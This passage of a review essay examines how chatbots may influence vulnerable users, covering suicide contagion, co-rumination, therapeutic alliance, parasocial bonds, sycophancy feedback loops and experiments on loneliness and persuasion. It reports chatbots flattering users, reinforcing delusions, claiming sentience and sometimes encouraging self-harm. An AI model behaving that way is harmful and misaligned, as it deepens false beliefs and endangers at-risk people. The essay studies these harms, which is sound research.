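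The calculation can also be reversed. If a celebrity's suicide affected only one person in ten, and those people had been at average risk, their risk would have to rise to 2.3 times that level to raise total suicides by 13%. The news might therefore affect the people it reaches about as much as a friend does.

The size of the group matters as much as the size of the effect. Suppose one person in 1,000 would suffer a particular harm in a given month anyway.

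| | Small effect on many people | Large effect on few people |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases expected anyway | 1,000 | 10 |
| Size of the effect | 13% rise | Odds ratio of 2.77 |
| Cases with the effect | 1,130 | About 28 |
| Extra cases | 130 | About 18 |

Each person in the small group faces almost 14 times as much added risk, but the large group has seven times as many extra cases. A chatbot could easily have both kinds of user, with millions who mention their distress once and thousands who confide in it every night. The relationship position could then be right about which conversations are most dangerous for the person having them, even if most of the harm came from brief exchanges in which no relationship had formed. Finding out which process accounts for more harm would require the effect size and the number of users for each, and nobody has all four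 numbers yet.

### From catching a friend's distress to confiding in one

The research on peers is also hard to apply to chatbots because it studies influence that runs from a suicidal person to someone who knows that person is suicidal. When a suicidal person confides in a chatbot, the chatbot has no suicidal thoughts to pass on. Hill and colleagues suggest that imitation may explain their results, since a friend's attempt seems to matter even when there is no death to grieve. A chatbot has made no attempt that a user could imitate, unless it is playing a character who has.

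Gavan and colleagues suggest that confiding suicidal thoughts to a friend may sometimes put the friend at risk. A chatbot has an advantage here because it faces no such risk. Hemming is reluctant to base advice on this suggestion, because friends are also a well-established source of support. *A systematic review and narrative synthesis* (Bilello, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes friendships as both a possible protection against self-harm and a possible source of risk. Discouraging people from confiding in friends could easily do more harm than good.

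The relationship position therefore needs evidence about how a listener affects the person who confides in them. Three bodies of work address this, and each describes a different thing a chatbot might do.

#### Belonging and being a burden

The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the interpersonal theory of suicide in 2005, and he, Kimberly Van Orden and other colleagues set it out in full in 2010. According to the theory, the desire to die comes from two painful states, perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belonging. Thwarted belonging combines loneliness with a lack of mutually caring relationships. Either state can lead to a passive wish to be dead. The desire becomes active when a person has both and loses hope that they will change. Acting on the desire also requires a reduced fear of death and pain, which is a separate part of the theory because most people with suicidal thoughts never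 make an attempt.

Carol Chu, Joiner and colleagues tested the theory in 2017 by pooling 122 samples. As the theory predicts, people who felt both burdensome and disconnected had more suicidal ideation, but the combination added only modestly to what each feeling predicted by itself. The theory describes reasonably well what many suicidal people feel, but it is less useful for identifying which of them are in danger.

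A friend can make someone less alone by calling, visiting or saving them a seat, and can give them evidence that they are useful by asking for help with a move or advice about a job. The friend's actions, as well as their words, change what the person believes about their place in other people's lives.

A chatbot can do some of this in words. If the person in the earlier example asks it whether their family would cope better without them, it can question the belief, ask what their sister would say, and suggest that they find out. It may also make a bad night less lonely. But it is poorly placed to supply evidence against the belief. A tired brother who stays on the phone for an hour shows that the person is worth that time to him. People like to confide in a chatbot partly because they can't wear it out, so its patience isn't evidence of whether they wear out their family.

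Talking to the chatbot may also replace the call to the brother. The person might then feel less lonely for the evening but lose the chance to learn that the belief was wrong. On this theory, a conversation could relieve one of the two states and leave the other in place, so the person might feel better without being any safer.

#### Going over problems together

In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for the way some friends repeatedly discuss problems at length, speculating about causes and dwelling on bad feelings. It combines the self-disclosure that makes friendships close with the repetitive focus on distress that makes depression worse.

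In a study published in 2007, Rose and two colleagues followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more later felt closer to their friends, but their symptoms of depression and anxiety also increased. The influence seemed to run both ways, since girls with more symptoms and closer friendships later co-ruminated more. Boys who co-ruminated also became closer to their friends, but without the increase in symptoms. The researchers did not assign anyone to co-ruminate, so something else about these girls might explain the result. The study also examined ordinary emotional problems in childhood, not suicide.

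In co-rumination, one friend keeps the other talking about a problem by asking what happened next, agreeing that it was awful and bringing it up again the next day. These conversations make the problem more vivid and the friendship stronger, so the friends are more likely to have another. Neither is being unkind, and both might call it support.

A chatbot that validates each complaint and ends its reply with a question about the user's feelings is doing most of what a co-ruminating friend does, and it is available at three in the morning. Unlike the friend, it has no troubles of its own to share. This might make the conversation less harmful, because the user hears about only one set of problems, or more harmful, because nothing draws attention away from them. Co-rumination between friends is also limited because a friend has to sleep, may get bored, or may become frightened and tell a parent.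 A chatbot has such limits only if its developer builds them in.

A content rule would have trouble catching a conversation that kept a user's attention on their misery for two hours, because each reply could still leave out suicide methods, avoid calling suicide a solution and include a crisis line. A developer would have to look at what the replies were encouraging the user to do.

#### Working with a therapist

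The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between a therapist and a patient. Edward Bordin described it in 1979 as having three components: agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks that serve those goals, and a bond between them. Researchers usually measure the alliance with a short questionnaire and check whether patients with higher scores do better.

On average, patients who have a stronger alliance with their therapist do better. In 2018, Christoph Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy. This means that differences in alliance are associated with about 8% of the variation in how patients fared, a modest share but one that is consistent across types of therapy. The correlation was almost the same for therapy over the internet, so the patient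 and therapist apparently don't have to be in the same room. In all of these studies, though, the therapist was human.

As with friends, the correlation does not show which way the influence runs. Patients may think more highly of their therapist because they have started to feel better. Flückiger's group later tracked alliance and symptoms from session to session and found that, early in treatment, a good alliance was followed by fewer symptoms and fewer symptoms were followed by a better alliance. That supports the idea that the relationship accounts for some of the improvement, but it implies that the simple correlation overstates its effect.

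The therapist's job is to find out what the patient wants, propose a way to get there, explain why it should help, and stay reliable when the patient is angry or ashamed. The patient becomes more willing to say what is really going on and to try difficult things, such as making a plan for the next crisis. A therapist can disagree with a patient without losing the alliance, and handling the disagreement well may even strengthen it.

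The equivalent for a chatbot would be a conversation with an agreed purpose, such as getting through the night safely and speaking to someone in the morning, where the chatbot kept to that purpose even when the user wanted to drop it. People can agree on goals and tasks in writing, so a chatbot could plausibly offer a good part of what Bordin described. A sycophantic chatbot would fail because it would agree to whatever goal the user brought, including a dangerous one. It might still score high on the bond because the user enjoys talking to it, so a developer who measured only how close users felt to the chatbot would miss the failure.

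### Whether the bond is only parasocial

All three comparisons assume that a user can have something like a relationship with a chatbot. The main objection is that the bond is parasocial, making a lonely user more like a devoted television viewer than a friend or patient. Media researchers have studied such bonds for seventy years, so if the objection is right, their work would cover this attachment too.

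Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to explain why audiences felt they knew the people on their screens. They described such an encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development" (quoted in Banks, 2026, *Ghosting the Machine*). A television host can't hear the viewer, so nothing the viewer says affects the host's next sentence. The viewer can stop watching but can't change the subject. Years of viewing may deepen the viewer's feelings, but host and viewer can never work out together what they are to each other. Horton and Wohl called this "growth without development".

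A chatbot clearly fails to meet some of these criteria, because it answers what the user writes. The other criteria are less clear-cut. The user can change the subject, but the developer decides how the model behaves and can alter it overnight, so control does not rest with the two parties to the conversation. On mutual development, Banks argues that many conversational systems learn from their users, so the exchange changes both sides. In a typical chatbot, however, the underlying model stays the same during a conversation, and only the text it works from changes, including any notes saved from earlier sessions. This is enough to make its replies more personal over time, but the chatbot develops less than the user does.

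Researchers have not used the word "parasocial" consistently. *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* (Liu, 2025), a scoping review that surveys how the field has approached the topic, found that researchers tend to misconstrue parasocial interaction in terms of reciprocity and sociability. As chatbots became more interactive, researchers had started using the term for exchanges that no longer looked one-sided. Liu urges them to keep the concept within its intended boundaries.

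That advice hasn't settled the argument, because both sides can accept it. Banks concludes that the word should not apply to conversational systems. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) keeps it and argues that the essential asymmetry remains. In their view, the user gives social standing to a system that has no inner life and can't give any back, however well it remembers and adapts.

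Borges and Gill's own evidence seems to fit the term "parasocial" poorly, though. Borges built an AI agent with a name, a picture and a phone number and added it to group chats with his friends for two months. One friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt that the agent did not react. Borges and Gill call her hurt a parasocial response. But she could feel ignored only because she had good reason to expect an answer, and a television viewer has no such reason to expect one from a host. This is a single anecdote from a researcher studying his own agent, but it shows a kind of disappointment that Horton and Wohl's account does not obviously cover.

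### What Banks's argument establishes

Banks bases the case on a deliberately minimal definition of reciprocity, as an exchange in which each side's actions depend on the other's. The two sides don't need to have intentions, be human or be equals. A conversation with a chatbot meets this definition, so it is reciprocal in structure, regardless of what happens inside the machine. Banks then answers three objections.

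One objection is that the exchange is too unequal, since the chatbot gives nothing comparable and can't decline to take part. Banks replies that many human relationships are unequal too, and that a young child can't walk away from a parent. This is a good answer to the claim that inequality rules out a relationship, but it is less convincing about the inability to decline. Banks elsewhere counts that inability in favor of reciprocity, because such systems are built always to respond. But a friend's reply means something partly because the friend could have ignored the message. If users know that a chatbot answers everyone, its reply may make them feel less valued than the same words from a friend would.

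Another objection is that the relationship is a fiction in which the user treats an engineered product as if it had thoughts and feelings. Banks cites research showing that even people in intimate relationships with chatbots know they are talking to a machine and take this into account, such as by treating glitches as part of its personality. Banks adds that nobody can directly inspect another human mind either. The research is relevant, but it is about users in general rather than vulnerable ones. A person in a psychotic episode may sincerely believe that the chatbot is conscious or has a message for them.

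The last objection is that, although messages go both ways, the user is projecting feelings onto something that has none. Banks points out that people project onto dogs as well, and nobody calls a bond with a dog parasocial. If projection were enough to make a relationship parasocial, almost every relationship would be. However, while people may well be wrong about what a dog is thinking, it does get hungry, want to go out and become distressed when left alone, and its owner knows that it needs them.

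Banks makes a strong case that "parasocial", in its original sense, is the wrong word. This undermines the simplest version of the media position, in which a user is attached to a chatbot just as a fan is attached to a star. It also means a questionnaire designed for television audiences may miss much of what happens in a conversation, such as whether the user felt ignored or whether trust recovered after a bad reply.

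Meeting the minimal definition doesn't show that findings about human relationships apply to chatbots. An automated telephone menu meets it too, since the menu responds to the caller's choices and shapes the next ones, yet nobody expects a phone menu to protect people from suicide as a friend might. Banks has more than this in mind and mentions language, a lasting identity and long-term affinity. But then these extra features, rather than reciprocity itself, would have to produce the effects, and experiments are needed to test whether they do. Banks does not claim to have shown that chatbots help or harm anyone, and regards much of the alarm about chatbots and suicide as a moral panic based on mixed or limited causal evidence.

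Friends and therapists differ from a chatbot in ways that affect how each influences a vulnerable person. A friend has needs, and by helping to meet them a suicidal person can discover that they are useful. A friend also fears losing the person, and that fear often makes them interrupt a hopeless conversation and get help. A therapist has professional duties, including to act when a patient is in immediate danger, and can be held accountable for failing to do so. A chatbot has no needs or fears, and any duties belong to the company that runs it.

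Some findings about human relationships should therefore carry over to chatbots more easily than others. Co-rumination seems the most likely to, because it requires little more than a partner who keeps the conversation on the problem. The parts of the therapeutic alliance that depend on agreeing what to do could also carry over, if the chatbot can keep to a goal under pressure. The protection that comes from belonging is the most doubtful, because the interpersonal theory describes belonging as mutual care. But Banks reports that some users feel responsible for a chatbot's survival and growth, so feeling needed may be enough to protect them, whether or not the chatbot needs them. If this ordering is right, chatbots can reproduce the harms of human closeness more easily than its protections. Randomized trials of models trained to seek a relationship can test part of this by showing whether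 a warmer chatbot leaves people better off or only more attached.

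## The case that user and model reinforce each other

On the feedback view, a chatbot could change what a user believes just by continuing to agree, even if the user felt no attachment to it. The user supplies a belief, the model returns it with more confidence and detail, and the user comes back more convinced. Much of what the user receives is their own idea, so the influence comes neither from a message written in advance nor from a partner with its own aims.

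Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) give the main statement of this view in *Technological folie à deux*. Two of them are clinicians who had seen similar dynamics in British patients with emerging psychosis and mania. They argue that neither human biases nor chatbot flaws alone can explain the risk. People prefer information that supports what they already think, and a sycophantic chatbot provides it. They call the result a "single-person echo chamber", but say many aspects of their proposal are speculative.

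### How the loop runs

Suppose a user's colleagues went to lunch without them, and the user asks a chatbot whether this was deliberate. The model treats the suspicion as reasonable and elaborates on it, perhaps by explaining how workplace exclusion tends to start. The user takes this as a second opinion, although the model based it on the user's own account. The user then writes back with more certainty and brings up older incidents that now seem to fit. The model's next reply matches both this more confident message and its own earlier reply.

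Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations that began with a complaint. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played users with varying degrees of paranoia, and another played chatbots whose manner ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia in either side's message predicted more paranoia in the other's next message. But because the "user" was also a language model, the result shows how readily such models adapt to paranoia and is weak evidence about how people would respond.

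*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to applying it to chatbots because, in the classic cases, someone with a real psychosis passed a delusion to someone close to them, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This is a stronger objection to the term than to the idea that user and chatbot reinforce each other, which requires only that the replies depend on the user's belief and the belief depends on the replies. More importantly, the paper warns that without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases were suffering from.

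### The arithmetic of agreement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how quickly agreement can add up. It is easiest to use with odds instead of probabilities. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, *r*, which is how many times as likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. If the user treats every agreeing reply as separate evidence of the same strength, then after *n* replies:

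*posterior odds = prior odds × rⁿ*

Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that their colleagues are excluding them, which is odds of 1 to 19. The user assumes the chatbot would agree with them 90% of the time if they were right and 60% of the time if they were wrong, so *r* is 1.5. Ten agreeing replies multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The new odds are roughly 3 to 1, so the user now thinks there is about a 75% chance that they are being excluded.

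If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, the correct ratio was 1, the replies carried no information, and the belief should have stayed at 5%. The user also erred by counting the ten replies as separate evidence. Even if the first reply justified a ratio of 1.5, the other nine may have followed from it. Counting only the first would have raised the belief to about 7%.

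Disagreement would have a large effect under the same assumptions. The user expects the chatbot to disagree 10% of the time if they are right and 40% of the time if they are wrong, so one objection divides the odds that they are right by four. After nine agreeing replies and one objection, the user's confidence in the belief would be about 34% instead of 75%, as long as they took the objection as seriously as the agreement.

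A newspaper article about workplace exclusion might also make the user more suspicious, but its text would be the same whether the reader's belief was at 5% or 75%, and few people would count rereading it as new evidence. The contrast is not absolute, since readers can choose a newspaper that shares their views and a social media feed adapts to what they click. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point out that a search engine can only select from existing text, whereas a chatbot writes new text on demand. A chatbot can therefore keep giving the user new support for a belief, however unusual it is.

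### Whether careful reasoning protects the user

The formula assumes that the user misjudges the evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a user who reasoned perfectly from what they knew could still end up deluded.

In their model, a user and a chatbot discuss a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the user voices one side, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot has two relevant facts. If it is being impartial, it reports one of them at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports what the user just said, and makes something up if necessary. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. The new belief then determines what the user is likely to say next, which creates a feedback loop.

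The user started at 50%, and each reported fact had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the example above, so twelve more replies for the false side than for the true one made the user 99% sure of something false. The team simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became that sure of the false side. This happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened to half of users when every reply was. The other half became confident of the truth, since the chatbot had no built-in preference for either side.

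A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said, also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one did. Both chatbots reported falsehoods, so the sycophantic one did more harm because it fitted them to the user's opinion.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still select which truths to report. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. When most replies were sycophantic, these users tended to notice and stop trusting it. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still became deluded more often than with an impartial chatbot, because sycophancy is harder to detect in a chatbot that is sometimes informative than in one that always agrees.

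A simpler model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring. The advice combines real information, random error and a push toward what the user already thinks. Users who know the average size of the push can subtract it. Two people with opposing views then tend to move closer together, because the advice still gives them both real information. They move apart only if the unexpected part of the push is more than half the original distance between them. But the model covers a single piece of advice, so it leaves out any effect that builds up over repeated exchanges.

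These results show that a user doesn't have to be foolish to be misled, but they don't show how often it happens. The simulated users had no other source of information, while a real user could ask a colleague about the lunch. The loop should therefore be most dangerous for people who are isolated, or who have stopped telling others what they think.

The simulated users also voiced each opinion in proportion to how strongly they believed it. A user who thought a suspicion was 5% likely to be true would have raised it in one message out of 20, and voiced the opposite view and had it confirmed in the other 19. The earlier example assumed that the user raised the suspicion every time. That seems closer to how worried people behave, since they may bring up a fear constantly while still thinking it is probably false.

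### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths tested part of this account on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their best guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two", and a sequence like 8-10-12 seems to confirm it.

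When the sequences were random even numbers unrelated to the guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the researchers told the chatbot to confirm the guess, 8.4% did. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 that had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with the deliberately sycophantic versions. The ordinary chatbot had this effect without flattery, just by offering examples that fitted what the person had just said. But the task took about five minutes, and participants had no reason to care about the answer.

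*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) looked at how AI affects people's views of whether they were in the right in a quarrel. The study first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, they did so 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 cases where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

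Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read one reply that endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, 25% higher than the other group. They were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

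These results show most steps of the loop: the model agrees, the user becomes more certain, and the user wants to come back. The experiments did not follow people long enough to see whether the next conversation started from a stronger belief. The effect on people's sense of being in the right was larger after one reply about an imaginary dispute (62% and 43% in the two experiments) than after eight rounds about a real one. People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels, so this doesn't show that conversation weakens the effect, but it also gives no sign that belief builds up from turn to turn.

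The comparison also had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies that made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took attempts at a neutral reply as approval. Developers face the same problem, since users may read a chatbot's attempt at neutrality as agreement.

A warm, humanlike tone did not significantly change how far sycophancy shifted people's judgments. Neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more. Agreement can therefore change someone's mind without any bond. Seeing the adviser as objective did strengthen the effect. Participants often described the sycophantic models as fair or honest, which is the mistake the formula describes.

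### Chat logs from people with delusions

None of these experiments involved a vulnerable user in a long conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined such conversations. It analyzed the chat logs of 19 people. The users or their families had reported psychological harm from chatbots and provided the logs. Many participants came through a support group, and some cases had already appeared in news stories. One of the 19 users had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025.

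The team defined 28 message features and used another language model to label them. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% described users or their ideas as having grand significance. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too within the next few messages, and to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message, though people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write one.

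The chatbots readily went along with a grand theory of physics but were less likely to go along with an explicit wish to die. Moore and colleagues checked all 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the person's pain in about two-thirds of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in a little over half. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about one in ten, which is a terrible failure but was not the usual response.

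High rates of agreement don't show that the chatbots influenced anyone, because the users might have become just as deluded without them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities using almost the same set of logs. They estimated how much a delusional message from the user or the chatbot raised the odds of later delusional messages from each of them. They also estimated how quickly that influence faded, expressed as a half-life, the number of turns it takes for a message to lose half its influence.

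| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A statistical model in which influence ran both ways fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest average effect by far was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

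Public discussion usually blames sycophancy, but Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies did more to keep the delusions going. A chatbot works from the text of the conversation so far, so any delusion it has endorsed becomes part of what its next reply has to fit. A friend who went along with a strange idea might think better of it after a night's sleep and a talk with someone else, but a chatbot in the same conversation has only the transcript.

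The evidence that user and chatbot influence each other is weaker than the statistics suggest. The method tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's, but something else could drive both. If a user has a manic episode that lasts a week, delusional messages from both sides will cluster in that week, and each will predict the other even if the chatbot has no effect on the illness. Radio and television have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. With nearly 400,000 messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant. The messages also come from only 19 people, who were in the study because something had gone wrong. An experiment that could settle the question would be unethical because it would involve trying to make people delusional.

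The problem does not seem to be limited to the models in those logs. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed the behaviors associated with such spirals. This supports the model's side of the loop, but it cannot test the user's side, because the users' messages were already fixed and could not change in response to the newer chatbots' replies.

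### Whether this is another kind of relationship

People also reinforce each other. Chandra and colleagues suggest extending their model to powerful people surrounded by yes-men and to adolescent friends who co-ruminate. If the same equations describe a flattered boss and a flattered chatbot user, the feedback position could just be a mathematical version of the relationship position.

The relationship and feedback-loop positions overlap, but they make different predictions. The relationship position predicts that influence depends on how close the user feels to the chatbot. The experiments on tone and authorship suggest that a loop can run without closeness if the user regards the chatbot as a neutral authority. Loops between two people also differ from loops with a chatbot because the other person brings in information from elsewhere. A yes-man has his own opinions, even if he hides them,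 and a co-ruminating friend has other friends. A chatbot may have no information about the user's life except what the user tells it.

A bond could still make the loop stronger, and may be what makes an ordinary tendency to agree dangerous. In the formula, trust affects *r* and conversation length affects *n*. If a user who trusted the chatbot more gave each reply a ratio of 2 instead of 1.5, ten replies would raise the 5% belief to 98%. With a ratio of 1.2, it would reach only 25%. All 19 people in the chat logs had expressed affection for the chatbot, so we cannot tell from those logs whether a loop would have gone as far without that affection.

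### Delusion, hopelessness and information about methods

The feedback position explains delusions best, because a delusion can become more elaborate and more firmly held with each exchange. It explains much less about the harm from a reply that describes a suicide method, which can hurt someone on first reading without changing what they believe about themselves or the world. A feedback loop might help explain why a safeguard failed late in a long conversation, but the danger would still come from the information, as the media position holds.

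Hopelessness is somewhere between the two. "My family would be better off without me" is a belief, and in principle repeated agreement could strengthen it as it strengthens a suspicion about colleagues. But a chatbot is more likely to contradict that sentence than endorse it. The greater risk may come from smaller claims that seem harmless to accept. A user says that their sister hasn't called for two weeks, that a friend sounded impatient and that nobody asked about the hospital appointment. Each time, the chatbot replies that this must hurt and that it makes sense to feel unwanted. Even if every statement is true, the user may come away with more reason to think they are a burden.

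This resembles the simulated chatbot that reports only true facts but chooses the ones that suit the user, except that here the user does much of the choosing. It is still a conjecture that such conversations deepen hopelessness. The experiments measured confidence about number puzzles and quarrels, and the chat-log models tracked delusions, but none of them measured whether a user became more hopeless during a conversation.

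## Whether being answered changes the effect

If the media position is right, the magazine article and the chatbot's first reply in the earlier example should have about the same effect. Experiments that compare a conversation with a video or a written message can test this, at least for people who are not in crisis. But "interactive" can mean four different things, and most experiments change several of them at once.

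In its narrowest sense, being answered means contingency, where the reply depends on what the user wrote. Responsiveness, as before, means the user feels understood. Personalization means the reply uses facts about the user, such as their age or something they mentioned last week. Choice means the user decides what to ask and can change the subject. Each can occur without the others. A letter from a bank can be personalized without responding to anything the customer said. A search engine offers contingency and choice without making anyone feel understood. A novel can make a reader feel understood even though every copy is the same.

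Each meaning favors a different position. The feedback position requires only contingency, while the relationship position requires responsiveness and probably some memory of the user. If personalization caused most of the effect, tailored leaflets could have much the same effect, and the media position would need only a small change. Choice mainly affects which content reaches which person.

### Companionship and loneliness

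*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot with videos and human company. Online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube videos of their choice, or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same AI but were told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

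Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot, 7.1 with another person and 3.1 with YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points among people who did nothing. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that only human company matched the chatbot, but the evidence that the chatbot worked better than YouTube is weak. They tested whether loneliness changed within each group, and the fall in the YouTube group narrowly missed statistical significance. Based on the published figures, loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8, so there may have been no difference. The groups were small, with 54 people using the chatbot and 37 watching videos.

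The YouTube group could pick their own videos, so both groups had some choice. But the groups differed in contingency, responsiveness, personalization and medium, and probably also in subject matter, since people tend to talk about themselves in a chat. The experiment therefore compares chatting and watching as whole activities and can't show which feature of chatting helped.

A later experiment in the same paper separates the features better. Each of the 1,381 participants used one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first was the caring companion. The second was an assistant that would help with any topic but kept its language formal and unemotional. The third declined requests for anything except grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three were contingent because they answered what the user wrote.

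Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited chatbot. The companion's advantage over the assistant was about 70% as large as its advantage over the limited chatbot. Being answered did little by itself to reduce loneliness, and how the chatbot answered had a much larger effect. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more than twice as much of the companion's advantage as how competent it seemed.

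That analysis is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because participants rated the chatbot and their loneliness at the same time, and people who felt better may have rated the chatbot more generously. The companion also had a human name, while each message from the other two was labeled as AI-generated. So the experiment comes close to isolating responsiveness, but some of the effect may come from the companion's more humanlike presentation.

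A longer trial gave a less encouraging result. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 first-semester university students in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Every day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% with the peer and by about 2% with either the chatbot or the journal. Two weeks of replies from a supportive chatbot reduced these students' loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day and getting no reply.

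Both results can be right. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, and a chat may improve someone's evening without making their life less lonely. The peer also offered more than replies, since another new student may need company too and could become a friend. Li and colleagues based Sam on principles from relationship science, so the chatbot probably didn't do poorly for lack of supportive language. Their result fits the suspicion that belonging requires the other party to benefit too, though they didn't test that directly.

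### Political and health messages

Most experiments that compare conversation with fixed text measure opinions or intentions rather than feelings such as loneliness. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Most participants discussed an issue with a model instructed to change their mind, while some read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

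Hackenburg and colleagues found that a message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. Conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a message for both models. The paper gives the gain for GPT-4o as 41%, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

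But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and ran to seven turns, so participants who had one probably also read more arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each extra factual claim. At that rate, a conversation would have needed ten to twelve more claims than the message to explain the whole gap. The average conversation across all the experiments contained only about five, so facts alone probably don't explain the gap. But one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to rely on information, so the question remains open. A fairer comparison would give the reading group transcripts of other people's conversations on the same issue, so that they got the same amount of information but no replies to their own views.

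The same experiments tested personalization separately. Giving models facts about the participant, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. A strategy borrowed from deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judgment and exchange personal stories, was less persuasive than simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible.

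Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against the participant's view on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn motivational interview (a counseling style that draws out people's own reasons for change). All four moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The team had predicted that the effects would grow in the order listed, but none of the other three clearly beat the generic message.

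The arguments had similar content in all four conditions, so these experiments are a better test of whether being answered matters than a comparison between a short message and a long chat. But they could reliably detect only differences of two points or more. If conversation increased an effect of 2.5 to 4 points by half, it would add 1.25 to 2 points, which Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed, so their result is compatible with the British one.

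Two trials of health messages also found little benefit from conversation. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. The chatbot and the single AI message were equally personalized, using the person's age and gender. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot, but it raised their intention to take a stool test by about the same amount as the message did. The team could not rule out a small difference in either direction. About 65% of the chatbot's turns taught the participant something, while only 22% checked on their emotions, so the trial tests contingency with only modest responsiveness.

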